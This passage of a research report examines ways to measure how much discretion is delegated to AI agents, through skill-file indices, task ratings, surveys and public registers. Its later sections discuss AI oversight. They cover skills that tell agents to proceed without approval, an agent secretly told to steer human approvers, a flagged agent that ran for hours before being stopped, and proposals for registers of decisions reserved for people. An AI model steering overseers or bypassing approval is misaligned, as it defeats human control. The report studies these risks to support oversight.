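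The series therefore cannot measure how much discretion a society gives to AI, and its record for Claude.ai is too uneven to show whether that amount is rising. It gives better evidence of how delegation can grow, because it shows that people leave more decisions to Claude when they move similar work from a chat window to an agent, and that many people have made that move. OpenAI's data show that people are giving Codex larger jobs, which suggests that something similar is happening outside Anthropic, although a larger job does not necessarily involve more discretion.

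A statistical agency could build on Anthropic's linked survey to make something more representative, by recruiting a random sample of the population and asking each person for permission to analyse sessions from every AI product they use. The agency would then know whom the sample represents, and it could keep following people when they switch providers. This panel would cover individuals' own use well but miss agents that run inside firms without anyone's personal account, so the agency would also need a sample of businesses.

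## Published agent configurations and ratings of delegable tasks

Researchers can study usage records only if companies agree to share them, and each company's records cover only its own customers. Researchers can avoid both problems by reading the configuration files that people publish for their agents, or by rating which tasks an agent could take over.

### How the Agentic Adoption Index works

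Skills are saved instructions that an agent can reuse. By July 2026, developers had posted 3,797,117 skill files in public GitHub repositories. Each file has a short description of the skill, followed by the full instructions. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) used the descriptions to estimate which occupations' work people are preparing to hand over to agents.

The researchers kept 887,568 of the skill files. They dropped files whose text they could not retrieve, files without instructions, and files whose description was under 100 characters or not in English. They then used a language model to discard skills unrelated to work. They also removed duplicate descriptions, so each skill counts once no matter how many people copied it.

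A small language model turned each description into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. It did the same for 17,951 task statements from the American government's occupational database. The *cosine similarity* of two such lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts have little in common. Lee and colleagues averaged each task's similarity to all the skills, then combined the tasks in each occupation:

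Agentic Adoption Index = Σ importance of task × average similarity of task to all skills

The importance weights come from surveys of workers and add up to 1 within each occupation. Computer programmers score highest, at 0.191, and oral surgeons lowest, at 0.041. Lee and colleagues warn that the index is for comparing occupations and has no absolute scale, so a score of 0.191 does not mean that programmers have delegated 19% of their work.

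Because each score is an average over all the skills, a task that vaguely resembles most of them can score higher than one that a few hundred match exactly. A sentence about planning and coordinating, for example, is a little similar to almost any workflow. That may be why industrial production managers (0.171) score slightly above web developers (0.169), although two-thirds of the agent tools in *How are AI agents used?* are for software and other computing work.

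### What the index found

Most of the high-scoring occupations are not the ones that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, writing before large language models, expected computers to take over. Lee and colleagues divided the number of occupations that both measures rate high by the number that at least one rates high, and got 0.33. Two unrelated rankings, each split in half, would also give about a third, so the older estimates seem almost unrelated to where people publish skills, rather than inversely related.

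The index also correlates more strongly with ratings of what AI can do than with what people use chatbots for. The correlation is 0.56 with a rating of which tasks AI could learn, 0.47 with a rating of which tasks available tools could speed up, and 0.26 with observed use of Claude. Lee and colleagues reason that writing a skill takes effort, so people write one only where an agent can do the work reliably. That is plausible, but part of the pattern could also arise because the index and the two ratings all come from software processing the same kind of task description, whereas the usage measure depends on what people asked.

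The index rises with wages among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, and falls with wages among those that require a master's or more. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the best-paid professionals do work that is hard to specify in advance or choose not to write it down. Manual work may also contribute, since five of the twenty lowest-scoring occupations are kinds of doctor or dentist. The researchers control for whether AI tools can speed up the work, which should remove some of the effect of manual work but perhaps not all. The main results held when they rebuilt the index from about 53,000 skills in a separate marketplace.

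### What a skill file leaves out

A published skill shows that someone prepared a task for an agent, which is better evidence of delegation than a single chat. But like a tool download, it doesn't show how often the skill runs, what limits apply or how much is at stake.

The files may also become weaker evidence of a human decision. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that agents commonly generate the guidance files they later follow. *How are AI agents used?* reports that the share of new agent tool packages with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If agents write most skills too, the effort of writing a skill is no longer evidence of a human decision.

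Researchers can find some of the limits by reading a skill's full instructions as well as its description. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined the full instructions of 1.53 million English skills and found that about one in seventeen contains a line that loosens human checks, such as telling the agent to proceed without approval.

Settings files are more direct evidence, because some list the actions an agent may take alone. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public agent setups and found that 6.2% approve a broad class of actions in advance, such as running any Python program. The paper distinguishes between what a line in a file says, how the software interprets it, and what a running agent does with it, but does not measure the last of these.

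The meaning of a permission setting is easy to get wrong, and it can change over time. The scanner and a second program written to check it both treated permission to use a file-search command as permission to run anything, although Claude Code blocks the dangerous forms of that command. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. From version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, a setting that bypasses permission prompts no longer works when it appears in a project's own files. A yearly scan that didn't account for this change would miss the resulting loss of discretion.

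Public code repositories also record what happened after an agent proposed a change. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 9.6% of agents' proposals were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. Only 7 of 316 repositories had a stated policy on contributions from agents, so a study of written rules would have missed nearly all of this. The 9.6% figure may overstate agents' freedom, because a developer could have read the code before the agent submitted it.

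Stakes are harder to infer from files, so *How are AI agents used?* takes them from a survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. By that measure, most tools that can change something support medium-stakes occupations, with finance the main exception. The number of public tool packages that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. But an occupation's stakes can be a poor guide to a tool's. Medical tools, for instance, tend to process images rather than authorise prescriptions, so a doctor's rating would overstate their stakes.

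### Rating what agents could take over

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño start from the tasks instead. For their Agent Delegability Index, two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, assigned each of the 18,796 task statements to one of four levels. The models disagreed on about a third of the tasks, and for those the index used the lower level.

| Level | What an agent could do | Share of tasks |
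|---|---|---|
| No meaningful role | Nothing substantial | 25.9% |
| Augmentation | Help a person who does the task step by step | 24.1% |
| Partial delegation | Complete substantial steps, but a person must do an essential step or check the work | 47.6% |
| Full delegation | Complete the whole task, given the goal and access | 2.4% |

The models also flagged four barriers to delegation. A *physical* barrier means the task needs a body. An *accountability* barrier means a law, licence or liability requires a person to do the work or sign for it. A *trust* barrier means the task depends on personal care or persuasion. An *access* barrier means the task needs systems, data or places an agent would not normally reach.

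Physical barriers affect 94% of the work in elementary occupations, such as labouring. In office jobs the most common barrier is access, which affects 64% to 74% of the work, depending on the type of job. A firm can often remove an access barrier by giving an agent a login, so a change in permissions could matter most where these barriers are common. Clerical work has few accountability barriers (11%) and by far the largest share of fully delegable work.

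To check the ratings, a group led by one of the two researchers, with help from students, rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. They chose the same level as the models 71% of the time. Agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and small disagreements count less than large ones. That is high, but the check was smaller than originally planned, with three people rating 1,500 tasks each. Nobody recorded who rated which task, so it is also impossible to measure how much the raters disagreed with one another.

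The disagreements matter more for discretion than the overall score suggests. The human raters judged 50 of the 300 tasks fully delegable, but the models rated 42 of those only partially delegable. People and models mostly agreed that an agent could do the work but disagreed about whether a person still had to check it, which a discretion index would need to measure.

The new index ranks occupations in nearly the same order as an older one by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated whether a language model, possibly with extra software, could halve the time a task takes. The correlation between the two indices is 0.93. Before the main ratings began, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño registered a research plan in which they stated that a correlation above 0.80 would mean their index added little to measures of exposure. They now accept that it does not offer a new ranking, and point to the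 levels, the barriers and the coverage of many countries as its contribution. This seems right. Speeding up a radiologist's report is different from taking it over, but the distinction hardly changes which occupations rank highest.

### From task ratings to a world figure

The most useful part for a discretion index may be the arithmetic that follows. Each task gets a weight, its importance multiplied by how often workers do it. An occupation's score is the share of its task weight at partial or full delegation. The score for a country is then

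Σ (workers in occupation × occupation's score) ÷ all workers

and the world figure is the average across 146 countries, weighted by employment. This is the formula for average discretion, with workers as the weights and delegability in place of discretion.

In the index, clerical support workers score 78.3% and skilled agricultural workers score 17.4%. A country where 60% of workers farm and 40% are clerks would score about 42%. If those proportions were reversed, it would score about 54%, even though agents could do no more in either job. Every country gets the same occupational scores, so the gap between high-income countries (48.7%) and low-income ones (22.5%) comes almost entirely from the jobs people have. The world figure would rise if workers moved from farms to offices, even if AI did not improve. Holding the mix of occupations fixed would remove this composition effect.

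The researchers' source has no employment figures for the narrowest occupational groups in any country, so they took this detail from United States data for high-income countries and from Colombian data for all others. The choice of weights made little difference to the world figure, which ranged from 34.9% to 38.6%, close to the published 35.2%.

The choice of rater matters far more. Sonnet's ratings alone give 35.3%, and Haiku's give 51.4%. In a sample of 1,500 tasks, telling Sonnet that it was a coding agent with tools raised the share it rated at least partly delegable from 37.6% to 56.8%. Anyone building a discretion index should probably spend more effort on the scores than on the weights.

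The 35.2% also includes the whole of any task that an agent could do only in part. Counting only the working time that an agent could take over gives 29.5%.

All these figures estimate an upper limit on delegation, since a firm may keep a fully delegable task with its staff because the agent costs too much or because nobody will take responsibility for the result. The limit could still serve as a denominator if researchers surveyed what share of the delegable work in an occupation agents do without approval. They would not have to count every decision in society, but they would miss decisions that no worker made before, such as setting a separate price for every customer.

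### Scoring an agent from its code

A third method examines the agent itself. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* uses the code that connects a model to its tools to score the agent on five attributes, each with three levels. Three researchers tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. The table shows how closely their scores agreed, where 1 is again perfect agreement.

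| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing | Access to the internet and the host computer | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Interactions with no set end | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
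| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

Like Epstein and O'Halloran's index, the method involves looking for both powers and limits. Some of the evidence is very clear, such as the AutoGen setting that determines whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest score on human involvement, which means their agents never consult the user.

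Agreement was weakest, however, on what the agents could do. Developers add their own tools and combine AutoGen with other software, so the relevant code may be anywhere in the project. Observability is also only loosely related to discretion, because a log records a decision without preventing it. The human involvement score does not distinguish between types of action. The paper asks whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and concludes that the answer may depend on the action.

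Several of the ten applications are platforms on which users build their own agents, so their code does not determine how much freedom a particular agent will have. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent to find the minimum user involvement it needs to reach a required accuracy. But a principal may allow the agent more or less freedom than that minimum implies.

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* suggests using AI to score all open-source AutoGen applications, but leaves this to later work. Kapner and colleagues have since shown that software can inspect thousands of public setups, though they searched for a few specific patterns and did not score each agent as a whole. Scoring whole agents at that scale would first need clearer rules for scoring actions, because human raters disagree too much for their scores to show whether the software is accurate.

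### Whether a rise would mean more discretion

Researchers could easily recalculate the Agentic Adoption Index every year, but a rise would be hard to interpret. The formula averages over all skills, so doubling the number of skill files changes nothing if the mix stays the same. Suppose 10 of 100 skills have a similarity of 0.5 to a dentist's tasks and the rest have 0.05, which gives an average of 0.095. If dental skills double to 20 while other skills grow to 380, the average falls to about 0.073, even though people have prepared more dental work for agents. Counting the skills that closely match each occupation would fix this, but the count would still include abandoned files and would not show what any agent is allowed to decide.

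The Agent Delegability Index is also repeatable and has a frozen rubric, but a frozen rating model would lack information about what later agents can do. Researchers would have to describe the new agents to the old model or switch to a newer one, and either change could shift the result more than a year of progress would. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño say that later versions of the index will not be interchangeable with this one. Even if measured perfectly, a rise in the index would show only that agents had become more capable or that more people worked in jobs suited to agents.

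Of the three, only code inspection could detect a principal loosening the rules. If an application consulted its user after every step last year and never does now, its agent has gained discretion, unless the developer has moved the approval rule elsewhere. A yearly series could follow a fixed group of public repositories, add new ones each year, and record each permission with the version of the software that interprets it. The series would mostly describe programmers who work in public. Researchers could learn little about anyone else unless private firms disclosed their settings.

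## Surveys of organisations and public registers of automated decisions

Private firms rarely publish their agents' settings, but researchers can ask managers about them, and governments can require firms to report. Surveys reach many industries quickly. Registers, in which firms must file a record of each decision or system, can be far more detailed but so far cover only a few fields.

### What managers say their agents may do

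The consulting firm EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 senior business and government leaders. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 41% said their organisations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

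The two figures resemble a delegation ratio and a constraint ratio, but they count organisations instead of powers and limits. A company counts towards the 41% whether it lets one agent approve one kind of decision or lets agents run its whole purchasing department. Only 6% have full control coverage, so at least 35% of organisations must let agents make material decisions without it. The survey can't show how many decisions that involves.

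Managers may also disagree about what counts as material. Questions about particular powers leave less room for interpretation, and they produced lower figures. Agents could initiate financial transactions at 21% of organisations, and sign and execute contracts at 19%. Even "initiate" is ambiguous, because a person may still have to approve the transaction.

Organisations with more control were also more willing to delegate. Among those with the full chain of control, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the others. For regulatory filings, the figures were 46% and 24%. Good controls may make managers more confident, or companies that delegate a lot may need better controls. Powers and limits tend to go together, as in the laws Epstein and O'Halloran studied, so a survey has to ask the same respondents about both. It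 should also separate what agents are allowed to do now from what managers would accept.

Other surveys have asked similar-sounding questions and got very different answers. Dayanand's *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports a Harris Poll of 800 senior executives for Dataiku, which sells AI software. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* covers consumers. EY also polled 202 people in charge of AI at large American companies.

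| Who answered | What the figure counts | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers worldwide | Used AI that acted for them without human intervention in the past six months | 16% | EY |
| Business and government leaders | Agents can sign and execute contracts | 19% | EconoTimes |
| Business and government leaders | Agents can make or approve material decisions | 41% | EconoTimes |
| Large American companies that use agents | Some systems work without real-time human involvement | 85% | EconoTimes |
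| Senior executives | Rely on agents for daily work | 86% | Dayanand |

A plot of these figures by date could show a steep rise or a steep fall in "autonomous AI". An email sorter that runs overnight would put a company in the 85%, although the sorter has almost no discretion.

### A fall of 19 points in one month

A repeated survey can mislead even when the question stays the same. The technology news site VentureBeat asks its readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents change live computer systems without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among respondents at organisations with autonomous agents, the proportion who said they allowed some such changes or were building towards allowing them within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

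The overall share fell even though the mix of respondents changed in a way that should have raised it. People with the final say on buying AI were more permissive than other respondents, and they made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. Among these buyers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the 19-point fall. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. If July's group was about the same size and both were random samples, the difference would have a standard error of about six points, so a fall this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

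But the samples were not random. Different people chose to answer each time, and the standard error does not account for that. The two groups also seem to have differed in ways VentureBeat did not measure. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies probably did not adopt a testing tool that fast, so the August respondents may have worked at different kinds of company.

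The question also combines practice with plans. In August, 32% already allowed some unreviewed changes and another 24% were building towards them. If the fall came entirely from companies dropping their plans, no agent lost any discretion. Conversely, the combined figure does not change when a company carries out its plan and removes human review, even though its agents gain authority.

Plumb acknowledges that the result may not apply to the wider market, but it is still useful evidence that some companies are reconsidering. They have a plausible reason. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that an agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers during the past year. To find out whether companies are actually withdrawing permissions, VentureBeat would have to survey the same companies again and report current practice separately.

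### What official surveys ask

Government statisticians have much better samples. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, collects yearly figures on firms with at least ten employees. Both agencies draw their samples from business registers, so they know which firms did not answer and can adjust for them.

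The standard questions in both surveys, at least in 2025, asked about the use of AI but not whether it may act without a person's approval. Eurostat came closest with a category for AI that automates workflows or assists in decision-making, but a firm would tick that box whether the software decides or only advises the person who does. Another Eurostat category covers machines that move by making their own decisions, such as self-driving vehicles.

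Even with a good sample, a change in question wording can break a survey series. In late 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the measured share of organisations using AI jumped. A statistical agency that adds a question about agents should test the wording first and then keep it unchanged. If a change becomes unavoidable, the agency could give half the sample the old wording and half the new wording for one round.

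A survey could ask firms, "Can any AI agent in this business make a payment without a person approving it?" and then, "What is the largest payment it can make?" The maximum could rise or fall for years after nearly every firm had answered yes to the first question. Managers may not know the answers, so the agency would need to reach whoever administers the agents.

### A record for every moderation decision

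The European Union's Digital Services Act goes much further than a survey in one field, content moderation, which means removing or restricting what people post or sell online. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that hosts content must give the affected user a *statement of reasons* whenever it restricts that content. Online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, must also remove personal data from each statement and send it to a public database.

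Each record gives the type of restriction, the grounds for it and the relevant facts. It must also state whether automated means were involved. *Automated Transparency* (2024) notes that this covers both finding the content and deciding what to do about it. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the statement of reasons the most developed existing example of a record with prescribed content for individual decisions.

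*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) counted 1.49 billion statements of reasons in the first 100 days. Google Shopping filed 67.8% of them, and the clothing retailer Zalando filed nine statements. The European Commission's *Search "Statements of reasons"* page, which covers the previous six months, listed 10.7 billion statements in April 2025. In June 2026 the Commission listed 2.4 billion, a fall of 77%.

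Maynard, who built a public dashboard from the data in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, warns that almost any sum across platforms in effect measures Google Shopping, whose records are nearly all about product listings. A change in how one company screens listings could outweigh everything that happens on social networks. The totals are therefore weak evidence that platforms took back most of their moderation from machines, or even that they moderated much less.

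The automated share of decisions is also hard to compare over time. An undated count in the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* gives 3.8 billion statements in 180 days from 367 active platforms, with 43% of decisions fully automated. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, examined 439 million statements from eight large platforms in the database's first four months and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. These two results don't show that automation has fallen, because they cover different platforms and may draw the line between full and partial automation differently.

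A series for each platform would be more informative. The Commission already publishes monthly totals by platform and level of automation, and Maynard drew on them to cover every month since September 2023. Researchers could therefore build the series without processing the full archive of about four terabytes, but they would still have to trust what the platforms filed.

### Whether platforms label automation consistently

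*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the reports that the same law requires the platforms to publish. It used all 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated, while X labelled almost none. Facebook and Instagram labelled none, although their owner, Meta, describes extensive automated moderation in its reports.

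*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes earlier studies that found the same discrepancy at X, Facebook and Instagram. By late 2025 the Commission had standardised the reports, but the discrepancy remained.

The automated share can change because companies relabel their decisions, even if they moderate in the same way. Facebook and Instagram filed about 38% of the eight platforms' statements. If Meta relabelled them all as fully automated, the combined automated share would rise by 38 percentage points. Pinterest filed another 27% and labelled nearly all of them as partly automated, though it reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. Relabelling by these two companies could therefore move the share by up to 65 points, far more than most real changes in moderation would.

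Some platforms also seem to leave out most of their decisions. The table compares the two sources for actions platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
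| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |

Meta's counts agree fairly well, so a platform can report the number of decisions correctly and still be unclear about who made them. Filing is also irregular. X sent nothing on 52 days of the half-year and typically took a month to record a decision. Researchers should therefore use the date the platform made each decision, and wait for late records before calculating a quarterly figure.

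Platforms that fail to file can face investigations and sanctions, according to *Automated Transparency*, and Papaevangelou and Votta put the maximum fine at 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. But a company can meet the duty to file and still choose the label that suits it. Timing offers one independent check on those labels, because automated decisions tend to be faster. Trujillo and colleagues found that X often acted on content almost instantly while labelling the decisions as manual. The Commission discussed the database and the reports with large platforms at a *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* on December 2, 2026.

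### What a perfect moderation register would still miss

An automated decision may involve no discretion. Platforms often look for known terrorist videos or copyrighted films by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with a list, as Papaevangelou and Votta explain. A program that removes every match exercises no discretion. A model that judges whether a joke is hateful exercises much more, but both produce a record marked "automated". A discretion index would need another field for how much judgment the rule leaves to the software.

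The database also leaves out decisions to do nothing. Suppose a system checks a million posts and removes 10,000, then removes only 5,000 out of a million after the platform relaxes its rules. The database would show half as many automated decisions, although the system judged the same number of posts. Counting delegated decisions would require platforms to also report how many items their systems examined. This is fairly easy in moderation, where platforms could count the items, but few other fields have such a clear unit.

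Appeals provide evidence of what happens after an automated decision, which most usage records lack. In *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), the European Commission reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. People presumably appeal the decisions that look most mistaken, so the error rate for all decisions is probably much lower. Few decisions are appealed. Platforms filed more than 60 times as many statements in the six months to April 2025 as there were decisions appealed by users in two years.

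Comparisons over many years also depend on keeping the records. The European Commission withdraws the daily files from public download after 18 months and promises only five years of combined statistics on its dashboard. If researchers in 2030 find that a label meant something different in 2024, they will need their own copies of the files, or access to the Commission's archive, to correct for the difference.

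### Registers of systems instead of decisions

Most other public registers list AI systems without counting the decisions each one makes. American federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, which had more than 1,700 entries in 2024. It leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A tool that summarises meeting notes and a system that helps decide thousands of benefit claims can each appear as a single entry.

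Since 2025, agencies have had to mark a use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This label is useful as a rough measure of stakes but is a poor measure of discretion, because it can cover advice that an official then has to approve. The government replaced two earlier categories with this one, so counts from before and after the change are not comparable.

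The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. Companies that develop these systems must register them, and so must public authorities that use them. Private users do not have to, so a hiring product would appear once however many employers used it, and the entry would not show which employers let it reject applicants without review. Entries for systems used in policing and migration go into a section closed to the public.

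These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, 2027 would be the first full year of registrations. *Record Sufficiency* notes that the Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role. Those explanations could eventually show who decided in individual cases, but they go to the person affected and are not counted publicly.

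### A short list of decisions at AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies the risk that AI systems escape human control, propose a much smaller kind of register. They want AI companies to report how far agents run the companies' own research. They worry that an agent with the wrong goals could influence how a company trains and tests its next model.

The main disclosure would be a list of decisions that the company reserves for people. The list might include approving an expensive training run, releasing a model inside or outside the company, weakening the monitoring of agents, and shutting a system down. Companies would also report how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking, and describe any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway. No company has published a full list. Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain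 decisions" but has not said which.

These decisions are far rarer than routine ones. A company's agents might make ten million ordinary choices a year while people make 20 decisions about training and releasing models. If the company handed all 20 to agents, the agents' share of decisions would rise by only 0.0002 percentage points. Yet those 20 decisions determine which systems the company builds and what millions of users receive. An index weighted by stakes should therefore include every one of them, like the rare power-grid agents in the sampling example.

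Averages can also hide high-stakes delegation within research. If AI leads 26% of a company's research tasks, people may lead most of the work on every project, or AI may lead every task on about a quarter of the projects. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report the level of automation for each type of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads everything. Their argument for the flag holds even for readers who doubt that AI will escape control, because a project in which no person leads any part is overseen differently from one that is a quarter automated.

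A decision reserved for a person can still be a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. They suggest slipping flawed proposals into the approval process and reporting what share people reject. Airport security uses a similar test, in which fake weapons appear on screeners' X-ray images. Pistillo and colleagues concede that such tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. This bias would matter less for measuring a trend if it stayed the same from year to year.

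Surveys and registers would also measure the time between an agent's action and a human response. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The agent had more freedom during those hours than its permissions implied. A large volume of warnings could make these delays much longer. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them.

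The main weakness of a list is that it doesn't capture agenda control. A company can keep every decision on the list while agents choose the experiments and propose the only model for release. Companies might also define an "expensive" training run however it suits them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want common categories and outside checks. They point out that when the evaluator METR assessed Anthropic's progress in 2026, most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the published version.

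### What each method costs and covers

| | Surveys of organisations | Public registers |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Many industries, but often only people who choose to answer | Most large companies in one field, if they comply |
| Honesty | Little to lose, but managers may guess or want to look advanced | Penalties for not filing, but companies choose their own labels |
| Cost | Low, and mostly paid by the researcher | High, and mostly paid by the companies that file |
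| Comparability between years | Breaks when the wording or the respondents change | Breaks when the form or one large company's labelling changes |

Errors can be easier to detect in registers than in surveys, a practical advantage that the table leaves out. Trujillo and colleagues could find the mislabelled decisions only because the law makes platforms describe the same activity twice, whereas a wrong answer in an anonymous survey usually stays hidden. Statistical agencies could detect some wrong answers by visiting a small random sample of respondents and comparing their answers with the AI agents' actual settings. They could then correct the published figure, much as researchers could correct software's scores, and repeat the visits each year to see whether the gap between answers and settings was growing.

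A register is worth its cost for a few hundred decisions about training runs or power grids. For millions of email sorters it would mostly produce paperwork, and a good survey with a few visits to organisations would reveal more for the same money.
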